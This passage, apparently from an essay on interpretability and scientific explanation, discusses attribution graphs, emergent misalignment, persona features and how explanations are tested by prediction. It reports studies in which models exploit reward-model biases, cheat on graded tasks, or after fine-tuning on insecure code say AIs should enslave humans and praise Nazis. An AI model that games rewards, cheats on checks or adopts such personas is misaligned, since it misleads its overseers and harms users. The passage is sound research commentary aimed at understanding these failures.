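Engineers can say more if they fix the random seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random number generator. A simple sampler uses the generator to pick a number between 0 and 1, and assigns each token a stretch of that range equal in length to its probability. With the component, the first token covers 0 to 0.867, the second 0.867 to 0.984, and the third 0.984 to 1. Without it, the third token's stretch starts at 0.998. If the seed produces 0.99, the program outputs the third token with the component and the second token without it. If the seed produces 0.999, it outputs the third token either way.

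An engineer can replay a run with the same seed but with a component altered, to find out whether that component changed this particular output and not only its probability. She can also use the seed to derive the original output exactly. But the random numbers drawn during the run have nothing to do with the question or the network's training, so they explain only why this run differed from others on the same question. Replaying works less well for long replies, because once the replay produces a different token, every later draw applies to a different text.

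### Tracing one output through a network

In a real model, an engineer has to find the relevant components and work out what each adds to each logit. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed attribution graphs to find such components. Each graph traces a single output back through the features that contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method on an 18-layer model, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

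A transformer has attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each position. Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layers' output instead of rebuilding its own input, and one feature can contribute to several layers. Their transcoder had 30 million features, only a few of which were active at once.

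They then ran a prompt through this replacement model, keeping the original model's attention patterns and adding "error nodes" to supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is proportional to the first feature's activation, so the effects add together and the researchers can calculate each one. The features, the prompt's tokens and the output's logit form the nodes of the graph, and the direct effects form its edges. The full graph is enormous, so the researchers removed the nodes and edges that contributed little and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

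One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the name of a capital city. Together these raised the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut.

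The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups, then tested the hypothesis by intervening on the original model. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features promoting a capital hardly changed, and the model output the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the features promoting a capital, it output words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it output "Sacramento".

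Some of these results are better evidence than others. The method holds activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so features in those early layers are certain to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method does not guarantee. The change to "Sacramento" is especially persuasive. Damaging almost any important part of the network might make "Austin" less likely, but few kinds of damage would produce the capital of California.

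Anyone who knows some geography could have predicted "Austin". In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, the output was surprising and depended on chance. The model had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training. Asked for the top law schools, it listed five and then reminded the user to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime. Lindsey and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from the end of the list. The model mentioned 9-1-1 in 42 per cent of them and encouraged the user to vote in 56 per cent.

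The graph for the first word after the list contained features related to the reward-model biases and features for both endings. Inhibiting the bias features reduced mentions of 9-1-1 to 6 per cent and mentions of voting to zero. The bias features therefore help to explain why the model switched from law schools to civic duty, but not why one reply ended with 9-1-1 and another with voting, since they promoted both.

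Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published cases from these successes and say that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is subjective, but it is a reason not to assume that every puzzling output can be explained this way.

### Attribution graphs in late 2026

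Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* announced public software that lets outside researchers build these graphs, along with graphs for Google's Gemma models. The original graphs took attention patterns as given, which often hid the most interesting step. A later extension also traces those patterns back to features.

Two scores measure how much of a computation a graph covers. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts, and the best scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because the input from error nodes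 adds up over the steps of a path. If 10 per cent of the input at each step came from error nodes, only 59 per cent of the influence along a five-step path would avoid them.

Neither score measures whether a person would find the graph enlightening, so we cannot use them to check whether the estimate of a quarter still holds. Reading the graphs takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a way for language models to label and group the features. The researchers tried it on one model and a limited set of tasks, and the grouping ignores how the features influence one another, which is what a human reader would want to follow.

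Others have extended the method to new uses. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected tokens in a model's written reasoning, to look for places where the text does not match the internal computation. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies graphs to models that generate images. It ranks features by the influence a graph assigns them, then compares that ranking with one based on the effect of ablating each feature in the original model. On a scale where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the median agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across three models. The graphs are therefore a fair guide to which features matter, but researchers still have to run the ablations to check.

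### A result that experts did not expect

An attribution graph explains one token at a time, but sometimes the surprise is a new tendency that appears across many answers. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans describes the best-known case, an experiment that he, Betley and other colleagues published in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a novice asks for simple Python code and receives code with a security flaw that nobody mentions. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice.

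The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the model harmful in unrelated areas. A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers. A model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a stated reason rarely gave them either, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model with its safeguards removed.

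Most answers from the model fine-tuned on insecure code remained normal. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of harmful answers as 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Even someone who knew all about the fine-tuning should have predicted a harmless answer to any one question. But the model trained on secure code gave practically no harmful answers, so the insecure code was very probably a cause of each harmful answer the other model gave.

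The tendency itself also came as a surprise. Before publishing, the researchers gave other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. They report, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Including invented results was a sensible precaution, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. The passage gives no figures, so it does not show how much opinions differed.

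The survey shows that experts did not foresee the result, but it does not rule out that someone could have. Hempel claimed only that someone who had known the explanatory facts in time could have made the prediction, and later work partly supports him. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. Nadaf measured whether the first step of training on insecure code would make misaligned answers to 75 groups of questions more likely. This measurement predicted how the probabilities changed over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of nearly 0.8. Nadaf adds that much of the correlation arises because answers to some questions shift more easily than others, whatever the training data.

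### Personas as an explanation

Evans gave an informal explanation in his talk. A helpful assistant is unlikely to write insecure code and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Being malicious only when writing code would have fit the examples, but nothing in the training data penalised malice elsewhere.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for internal evidence of something similar. They worked at OpenAI, so they had access to GPT-4o's activations and could train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on those from a middle layer. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions rose most after the model was fine-tuned on bad advice or insecure code. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten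 that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

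Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many personas from its original training texts, some of them unpleasant. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an unpleasant persona because such a character would be more likely to give those answers. That persona also affects the model's output on politics, money or people, so the misalignment spreads.

Other observations fit this account. The toxic persona feature rose in every misaligned model examined, and the size of the rise perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones. The feature also rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although those models gave no misaligned answers in the tests. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice, or 75 per cent of the code, was bad. Some reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, mentioned a "bad boy persona"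 in those steps.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misaligned answers from the insecure-code model to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent. The reversal is weak evidence for personas, since many other accounts would also allow good examples to undo the damage done by bad ones.

The account leaves a lot out. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and none of these patterns matched the effect of steering with a single feature. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour and may need to study how the features interact.

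### Testing the persona account

Wang and colleagues selected their ten features for steering well, so the features' success at steering is unsurprising. If almost any feature could make a model misaligned, the experiment would provide little evidence about personas. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested personas, deception, refusal and the like, and also tested features drawn at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning. In the three models for which they report the comparison, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2 to 5 per cent of the time on average, and the random ones at most 0.2 per cent of the time. The most effective single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of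 the time, whereas fine-tuning had produced them at most 35 per cent of the time.

The researchers also found that the features whose activity rose most were not the ones that had the most effect when used for steering. In two of the models, the feature best at making an aligned model misaligned failed to repair misaligned models across all three areas of bad advice. Showing that a feature can produce harmful answers doesn't show that it produced them in a fine-tuned model.

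Nadaf tried to prevent the misalignment from forming. He gave an untouched model, Qwen2.5-14B, the same replies twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. He used the differences in its activations to find a small set of directions for the persona. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

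The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data. The removal may have prevented that learning, not just its spread to other behaviour. The experiment in which he added the directions does not have this problem, but he used only one model. In his own fine-tunes of that model, the educational code produced at least as much misalignment as the insecure code, unlike in the original experiment.

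Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller Qwen model on three kinds of bad advice. For each copy they chose the five heads that contributed most to a direction associated with misalignment, and replaced their outputs with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

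| Bad advice about | Unchanged | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five heads were the same in all three copies. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the chosen heads did better than all ten random sets in every copy. If replacing the chosen heads caused no new misaligned answers, they were necessary for about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance model. Haseeb and Tahir used matching random seeds with and without the replacement, which makes the comparison fairer. But they report only rates, so their results do not identify which answers would have been harmless without the heads.

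Other findings are harder to reconcile with the persona account. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, reports fine-tuning models on harmless but unusual preferences. After fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, 5.9 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, and after fine-tuning on scatological preferences, 4.5 per cent were. Another group had found a rate of 4 per cent after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code. Training on unusual preferences may also strengthen an unpleasant persona, but someone would have to measure the features to find out.

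In another case, bad training did not spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot, as the ordinary version does, unless the prompt made the request look like a graded task. A supporter of the persona account could say that this model had learned the persona of a ruthless exam candidate. But if supporters can always think of a suitable persona afterwards, the account fits any outcome equally well, which is the fault Hempel and Oppenheim found in explanations from empathy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the question of why narrow training spreads so widely "contested".

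### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

People are good at inventing reasons for things that have already happened, and a large network contains so many features that some will fit almost any story. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this is a serious problem for interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods, they found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs. They had tested a great many small regions and deliberately had not corrected for the number of tests. With 10,000 regions and a test that gives a false positive one time in 20, about 500 would appear to respond by chance.

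The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model that researchers often use to classify text. The researchers gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Many patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also told positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

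These two results involve different mistakes. A standard correction for the number of tests removes the chance correlations. The probe's success may be real, because even a random network turns "awful" and "wonderful" into different activations, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had worked out whether each review was positive.

Experiments with interventions can also mislead. The paper cites studies in which researchers found apparently meaningful features in random transformers. In other studies it cites, methods for finding circuits or matching a network to a simple algorithm gave plausible results for random networks. So even an explanation that has passed a causal test may be an artefact of the method.

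The first step in the proposed remedy is to apply the same method to a network that cannot contain the claimed mechanism, such as a copy with random weights, and check whether the real network gives a clearly better result. Twenty random copies are enough for a simple test, because if all 21 networks were equally likely to score highest, the real one would do so only one time in 21, or just under 5 per cent of the time. Researchers can test narrower questions by randomising a single block of the network or shuffling the labels, often with little extra work.

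A network with random weights would be a poor comparison for emergent misalignment, because it produces gibberish rather than harmful advice. The random features, directions and heads in the experiments on personas are better controls, because they show that the effects depended on what the researchers chose to change.

Researchers can also discover that their first explanation of an output was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" and whose second ended with "rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line. Instead, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and steering against them changed the final word only when it was done there. The researchers knew the rhyme from the start, but the experiment could still have shown that the model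 chose it at the end of the line.

### When several explanations pass

An explanation can beat a random network without being the only one that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and calls it a problem of identifiability. In statistics, a question is identifiable if the available evidence could single out one answer.

A network might have two separate parts, A and B, that each detect harmful requests, and refuse if either detects one. Ablating either part alone would change nothing, because the other would still trigger the refusal. A researcher looking for the smallest set of parts that preserves the refusals might report A alone, and a colleague might report B alone. Both reports would pass the test, and neither part is more important than the other. Repeating the experiment with more requests would not help choose between them. Ablating both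 parts would show that at least one is necessary, and restoring them one at a time would show that either is enough.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit. The paper accepts this as a reasonable policy, but points out that simplicity gives no reason to choose between A and B. It recommends reporting all the explanations that survive, just as a medical trial reports a range for the size of an effect. It also recommends stating what behaviour the researchers want to explain, what kinds of explanation they considered, how large the remaining errors are, and how much the result changes with different data or settings. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

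The persona features may be a case like A and B. In Gemma 2, one of the models Vetter and colleagues studied, three features each produced misaligned answers more than 30 per cent of the time. The features also produced different kinds of harmful answer to the same prompt, from declarations of world domination to rigid views about men and women. If a fine-tuned model praises a dictator, researchers can reasonably say that features of this kind made the answer more likely. To name one of them as the cause, researchers would have to suppress the features separately and together in that model and see when the praise becomes less frequent.

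## Should an explanation of a model be judged by its predictions?

When several explanations fit what a model has done so far, researchers can look for a case where they lead to different predictions. Researchers who do this treat successful prediction as evidence that an explanation is true. A stronger claim is that predictive power is part of what an explanation is, so an account that supports no predictions explains nothing. The symmetry thesis was one version of this claim.

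A person can accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger one. Suppose a stray particle from space flips one bit in a computer's memory while a language model is running, and the model outputs "Perth" as the capital of Australia. The particle explains the output. But if the flip left no trace and will never happen again, nobody can test this explanation, and an engineer who proposed it would be right without having any evidence for it.

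### Explanations as tools for making predictions

Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, defends a position between these two claims. She agrees that the symmetry thesis failed, but thinks philosophers overreacted by leaving prediction out of their theories of explanation. Even Hempel retreated in 1965, when he reprinted his 1948 paper with Oppenheim without the paragraph that traced the importance of explanation to its potential predictive force.

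The symmetry thesis requires that an explanation could have been used to predict the event it explains. Douglas requires only that it help people make further predictions that they can test. The doctor's explanation of the mayor's paresis meets Douglas's condition. She could not have predicted that he would fall ill, but she can predict that nobody without syphilis will develop paresis, and that the disease will become rare wherever doctors treat syphilis early.

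Douglas argues that every familiar type of explanation can be useful in this way. Astronomers who explained the planets' motions by Newton's laws could predict the path of Uranus. When Uranus strayed from that path, they looked for another planet and found Neptune. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but in that case the error was in the laws. Someone who explains rain by low air pressure will soon find that they also need to include temperature and moisture. When a prediction turns out wrong, a person who knows the mechanism can also work out which part of it has failed.

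She also uses this idea to say why people need explanations. Philosophers sometimes imagine a demon that knows every fact about the world and can calculate the whole future. Salmon once argued that we would still want explanations if we had the demon's powers, though he later wrote that the demon would have no occasion to ask why. Douglas replies that we need explanations because, unlike the demon, we find the world too complicated to think about without them. An engineer who has a network's weights is a little like the demon, since she can calculate the output for any input. But there are far too many inputs to try them all, and an account of the mechanism can suggest which ones are worth trying.

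Predictions also help protect people from being misled by their own sense of understanding. Douglas cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who argued that this sense can come from overconfidence and hindsight. Once people know how something turned out, they easily settle on a story they would never have thought of beforehand.

Douglas's condition rules out stories such as Rudyard Kipling's account of how the leopard got its spots, because nobody can draw a successful prediction from it. But her condition allows someone to explain storms by falling barometers, since that explanation yields many further successful forecasts. Douglas herself calls the barometer a lousy explanation of the weather, so the number of correct predictions can't be all that matters. To show that falling barometers don't explain storms, we need to predict what will happen when someone tampers with a barometer.

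### Effects, outputs and frequencies

Suppose an engineer claims that a particular feature makes a model refuse harmful requests. She might make any of three predictions, each of which tests something different: that the model will comply if she ablates the feature, that it will refuse a request nobody has tried before, or that it will comply with about one harmful request in 10,000.

The prediction about ablation is the most direct test of whether the feature is a cause, but a weak one if she chose the feature because ablating it had stopped refusals in similar chats. The prediction about a new request is easier to check, but something that only correlates with the behaviour can pass it, as some of the attention heads in the bracket networks did. That prediction is most informative when a rival explanation predicts a different output.

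How often the model complies with harmful requests depends on its users as well as the model. Suppose the feature is weak in one rare language, so that the model complies with one in 50 harmful requests in that language and with no others. If one harmful request in 200 is in that language, the model will comply with one in 10,000 overall. Studying the mechanism might help the engineer find the rate of compliance in that language, but she needs a record of users' requests to find how many harmful ones are in it. If her forecast is wrong, she may have misjudged the users rather than the mechanism. Jones and colleagues also showed that this kind of forecast can be made without an explanation.

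### A neuron for doctors or for men

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if repeated studies find the same mechanism and the finding holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it implies what will happen in untested conditions. Lee and colleagues say engineers need falsifiable claims to repair a known fault, reproducible ones to detect a faulty mechanism behind outputs that look fine, and predictive ones to anticipate failures.

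Their imaginary translation model shows why the first two requirements are not enough. The neuron behind its masculine "el" might respond to doctors or to men, who are the same people in its training texts:

| Sentence | If it responds to doctors | If it responds to men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his stethoscope | Active | Active |
| The woman lost her stethoscope | Inactive | Inactive |
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | Active | Inactive |
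| The man lost his stethoscope | Inactive | Active |

In the last sentence, the man is not a doctor. The training texts contain only the first two kinds of sentence, so a researcher could test a million such sentences without learning which reading is right.

The other sentences can add a lot of evidence. Suppose that, to allow for noise, each reading gives a probability of 0.95 to the state in the table and 0.05 to the opposite state. If the neuron is inactive for "The doctor lost her stethoscope", that result is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as probable if the neuron responds to men. Three independent results like this favour that reading by 19³, or nearly 7,000 to one.

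The two readings call for different actions. If the neuron responds to doctors, an engineer has reason to break the link between the profession and the masculine form. If it responds to men, removing it would damage the model's grammar without correcting any bias. The table also allows for results that fit neither reading. A neuron active for all but the second sentence responds to anyone who is a doctor or a man, and one active only for the first responds only to male doctors.

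Even if the neuron responds to men, the model may still be biased. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't indicate the doctor's sex. If the neuron is active for this sentence, an earlier part of the network may have linked "doctor" with men, or the model may use the masculine whenever the sex is unknown. "The nurse lost a stethoscope" could help distinguish the two. The model would output "el enfermero" if it defaults to the masculine, but probably "la enfermera" if it infers sex from the profession.

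Lee and colleagues describe a real case in which the training data suggested a fault that a network need not have. In popular datasets for training programs to decide whether one sentence follows from another, a program could often find the right answer by looking at only one of the two sentences. But researchers later showed that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut. A shortcut in the data is a reason to test whether the network uses it, just as doctors and men appearing together in the data is a reason to try sentences about female doctors.

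Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against their requirements. The models that graded knee X-rays are examples of concept bottlenecks.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three requirements, but the ratings are broad and don't show whether a particular finding is sound. For instance, the attention patterns in the bracket networks helped predict how networks trained with new settings would treat unfamiliar strings. Although probes do best on reproducibility, a reproducible probe may still find information that the network never uses.

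### Other marks of a good explanation

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a longer list of criteria. They were partly responding to a case in which two groups studied the same small task and gave contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. Under their framework, an explanation must first concern the network itself and not the sampling of tokens, refer to things that really exist inside the network, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. Researchers can then compare the explanations that qualify by their "virtues", qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true.

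On this view, an explanation must imply something that could turn out false, but how well its predictions succeed is a matter of degree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of success:

accuracy = P(data the researchers already had | explanation)

fruitfulness = P(data they had not yet seen | explanation)

Because the formulas have the same form, some philosophers conclude that it makes no difference whether a result came before or after the explanation, since the result is equally probable either way. Douglas, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, thinks it does make a difference, because people can adjust an explanation to fit results they already know. Suppose the engineer's refusal feature has no effect on web pages, so she adds "except on web pages" to her explanation. The feature then fails on poems, and she adds another exception. Her explanation fits everything she has seen,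 but she has no better idea of where it will fail next. If she had correctly predicted the failure on poems, nobody could suspect her of adjusting her explanation to fit it.

The framework discourages such exceptions by asking for explanations that are "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Each explanation gets the score

log(accuracy) − complexity

and is hard to vary if every small change to it would lower the score. If "except on poems" raises the logarithm of the accuracy by 2 but adds 5 to the complexity, the score falls by 3 and the exception isn't worth adding. The difficulty is in measuring complexity. Researchers could count the things an explanation mentions, the length of its statement, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures may rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure for interpretability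 as an open question.

Another virtue is precision. A precise explanation is more likely to be wrong than a vague one. "The model sometimes refuses" will pass almost any test because it rules out so little, but it would do little to help someone decide whether to release the model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count lawfulness as a virtue, meaning that an explanation appeals to general principles about neural networks. They do not require it, and none of the methods they rate does well on it. Clustering (sorting inputs or activations into groups), sparse autoencoders and accounts of circuits all get the lowest mark, while compact proofs get a middling one. They compare researchers who only catalogue features to a biologist who names every beetle in a forest but never asks how the species evolved. General principles would help researchers know what to expect in a network that nobody has studied.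 That is a good reason to look for them, but it doesn't rule out explaining a single output without them.

### Predicting errors from a mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tested whether knowing how a model gets familiar questions right helps predict when it will get unfamiliar ones wrong. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on five tasks whose mechanisms researchers already knew at least in part.

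One task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". The model finds whether the right name comes first or second, then outputs the name in that position. The researchers found a set of directions in the activations that encodes this position. For each new prompt, they copied the position from the new run into runs on older prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the new prompt's answer is its first name, an older prompt that mentions Clara and then David, and whose answer is David, should now produce "Clara". The more often the copying had the expected effect, the more confident the researchers were that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

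They compared it with the model's own confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave its output tokens, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores are the same kind as those for the bracket networks, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Another task was to decide whether a price lay between two limits. The new prompts replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96 to 91 per cent.

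| Method | Prices in dollars | Prices in lira |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the causal variables | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probes were the best predictors on the dollar prompts but did little better than the model's confidence on the lira prompts. Someone who had tested only familiar prompts would have chosen the wrong method. A probe trained at the location of the causal information did only slightly better than the other probe, so knowing the location wasn't enough. The researchers predicted much better by checking whether the information still had its usual effect.

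Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of ten kinds of unfamiliar prompt, and its average score was about 14 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. When the sentences about Anna and Ben used names from other languages, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence. It did worse than confidence on longer prompts in an instruction-following task, scoring 0.86 against 0.93.

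These results support the causal accounts, because the predictions relied on those accounts and were tested on prompts that had not been used to develop them. But the researchers had to know the mechanism beforehand, and they chose changes to the prompts that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. They also tested the methods on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the scores show how well a method picks out errors but not how many errors a user would encounter.

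Huang and colleagues also found that a strong cause can be a poor predictor. Some activations in early layers had large effects on the output but were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. When two sets of activations have similar causal effects, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts correct answers. This is sensible for explaining why the model fails on one prompt and not another, but the early activations matter as much as the later ones for explaining how it produces any answer.

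### A visual illusion for a language model

A language model receives text only as a list of tokens, so it can't see how much room is left on a line. Yet it learns to break fixed-width lines in the right places. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, then used the mechanism to find a way to fool it.

One prompt has lines of at most 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, just before the name of a chemical element. If the element is tin, a space and the word bring the line to 46 characters, which fits, but if it is aluminum, the line would reach 51 characters, so the model should start a new one.

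To decide when to start a new line, the model tracks the number of characters since the last line break and the usual line width. Attention heads compare the two to estimate how much room is left, and the model combines this estimate with the length of the next word. Each head is useful only for a certain range of remaining space. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that others would cover the rest, much as astronomers inferred another planet beyond Uranus.

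A good predictive score could have misled the researchers about how the model represents the count. A probe that assumes the count lies along a straight line in the activations accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the true count. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisted curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. Ablating these dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Substituting a different count in them changed whether the model broke the line.

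To design the illusion, the researchers examined what else the counting heads did. At a line break, these heads normally give weight to the previous line break, which marks where to start counting. In records of code changes, they also gave weight to the characters "@@", which separate parts of the record. This suggested that "@@" might disturb the count in ordinary prose, so the researchers added it to the prompt about aluminum without changing the line's length. The heads then gave some of their weight to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the line break as it had before.

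Strange characters might confuse a model for many reasons, so the researchers tried 180 other pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79 but left it the most likely output. A few lowered it much more, and most of those looked like code or separators. The pairs that drew more weight from the counting heads also tended to lower the probability further, as we would expect if the heads were responsible. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two lines.

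This is the use of explanation that Douglas has in mind. A person can predict that a model will break a line after 50 characters just by counting them, but few people would have thought of testing "@@" without knowing about the heads. Gurnee and colleagues note that they left out a lot, including how the model deals with uncertainty in its count and combines the widths of several earlier lines. The mechanism also doesn't show how often the illusion would affect users, which depends on how often they paste such characters into their text.

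The description of the curve may also hold only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares a model's activations with an ideal helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18 per cent for counts from 20 to 300. A closer fit did not guarantee more accurate line breaks. Training the model to follow the helix raised the fit for counts from 20 to 150 to 93 per cent, but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters. When the model was instead trained directly on line breaks, the fit rose only to 73 per cent, but the line breaks were off by 4.6 characters.

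### Descriptions that predict only activations

Researchers at OpenAI tried to use prediction to test explanations automatically. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 received texts along with a neuron's activation at each token, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). A language model then used this description to guess, or "simulate", the neuron's activations on a text. The description's score measured how closely the guesses correlated with the real activations.

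A description can score highly even if it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains "stop" ten times, six of them after one of these words. If the description is "the word 'stop'", the simulator will mark all ten and be wrong about four. The correlation will still be about 0.77, because the simulator is right about the six real cases and the 990 other tokens.

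A more basic limitation is that the simulator predicts only when a neuron is active. A perfect score would show that the description fits the texts that activate the neuron, but not that the neuron affects the output.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, in two ways. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that referred to the concept in its description and on no others. They also changed the neurons' activity to see whether the neurons carried the concept's influence on the output. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. The descriptions may be only part of the problem. If many neurons carry a concept together, changing one of them will do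 little, even if its description is roughly right. Huang, Geiger and colleagues also questioned whether single neurons are the right things to explain, and whether ordinary language is precise enough to explain them.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

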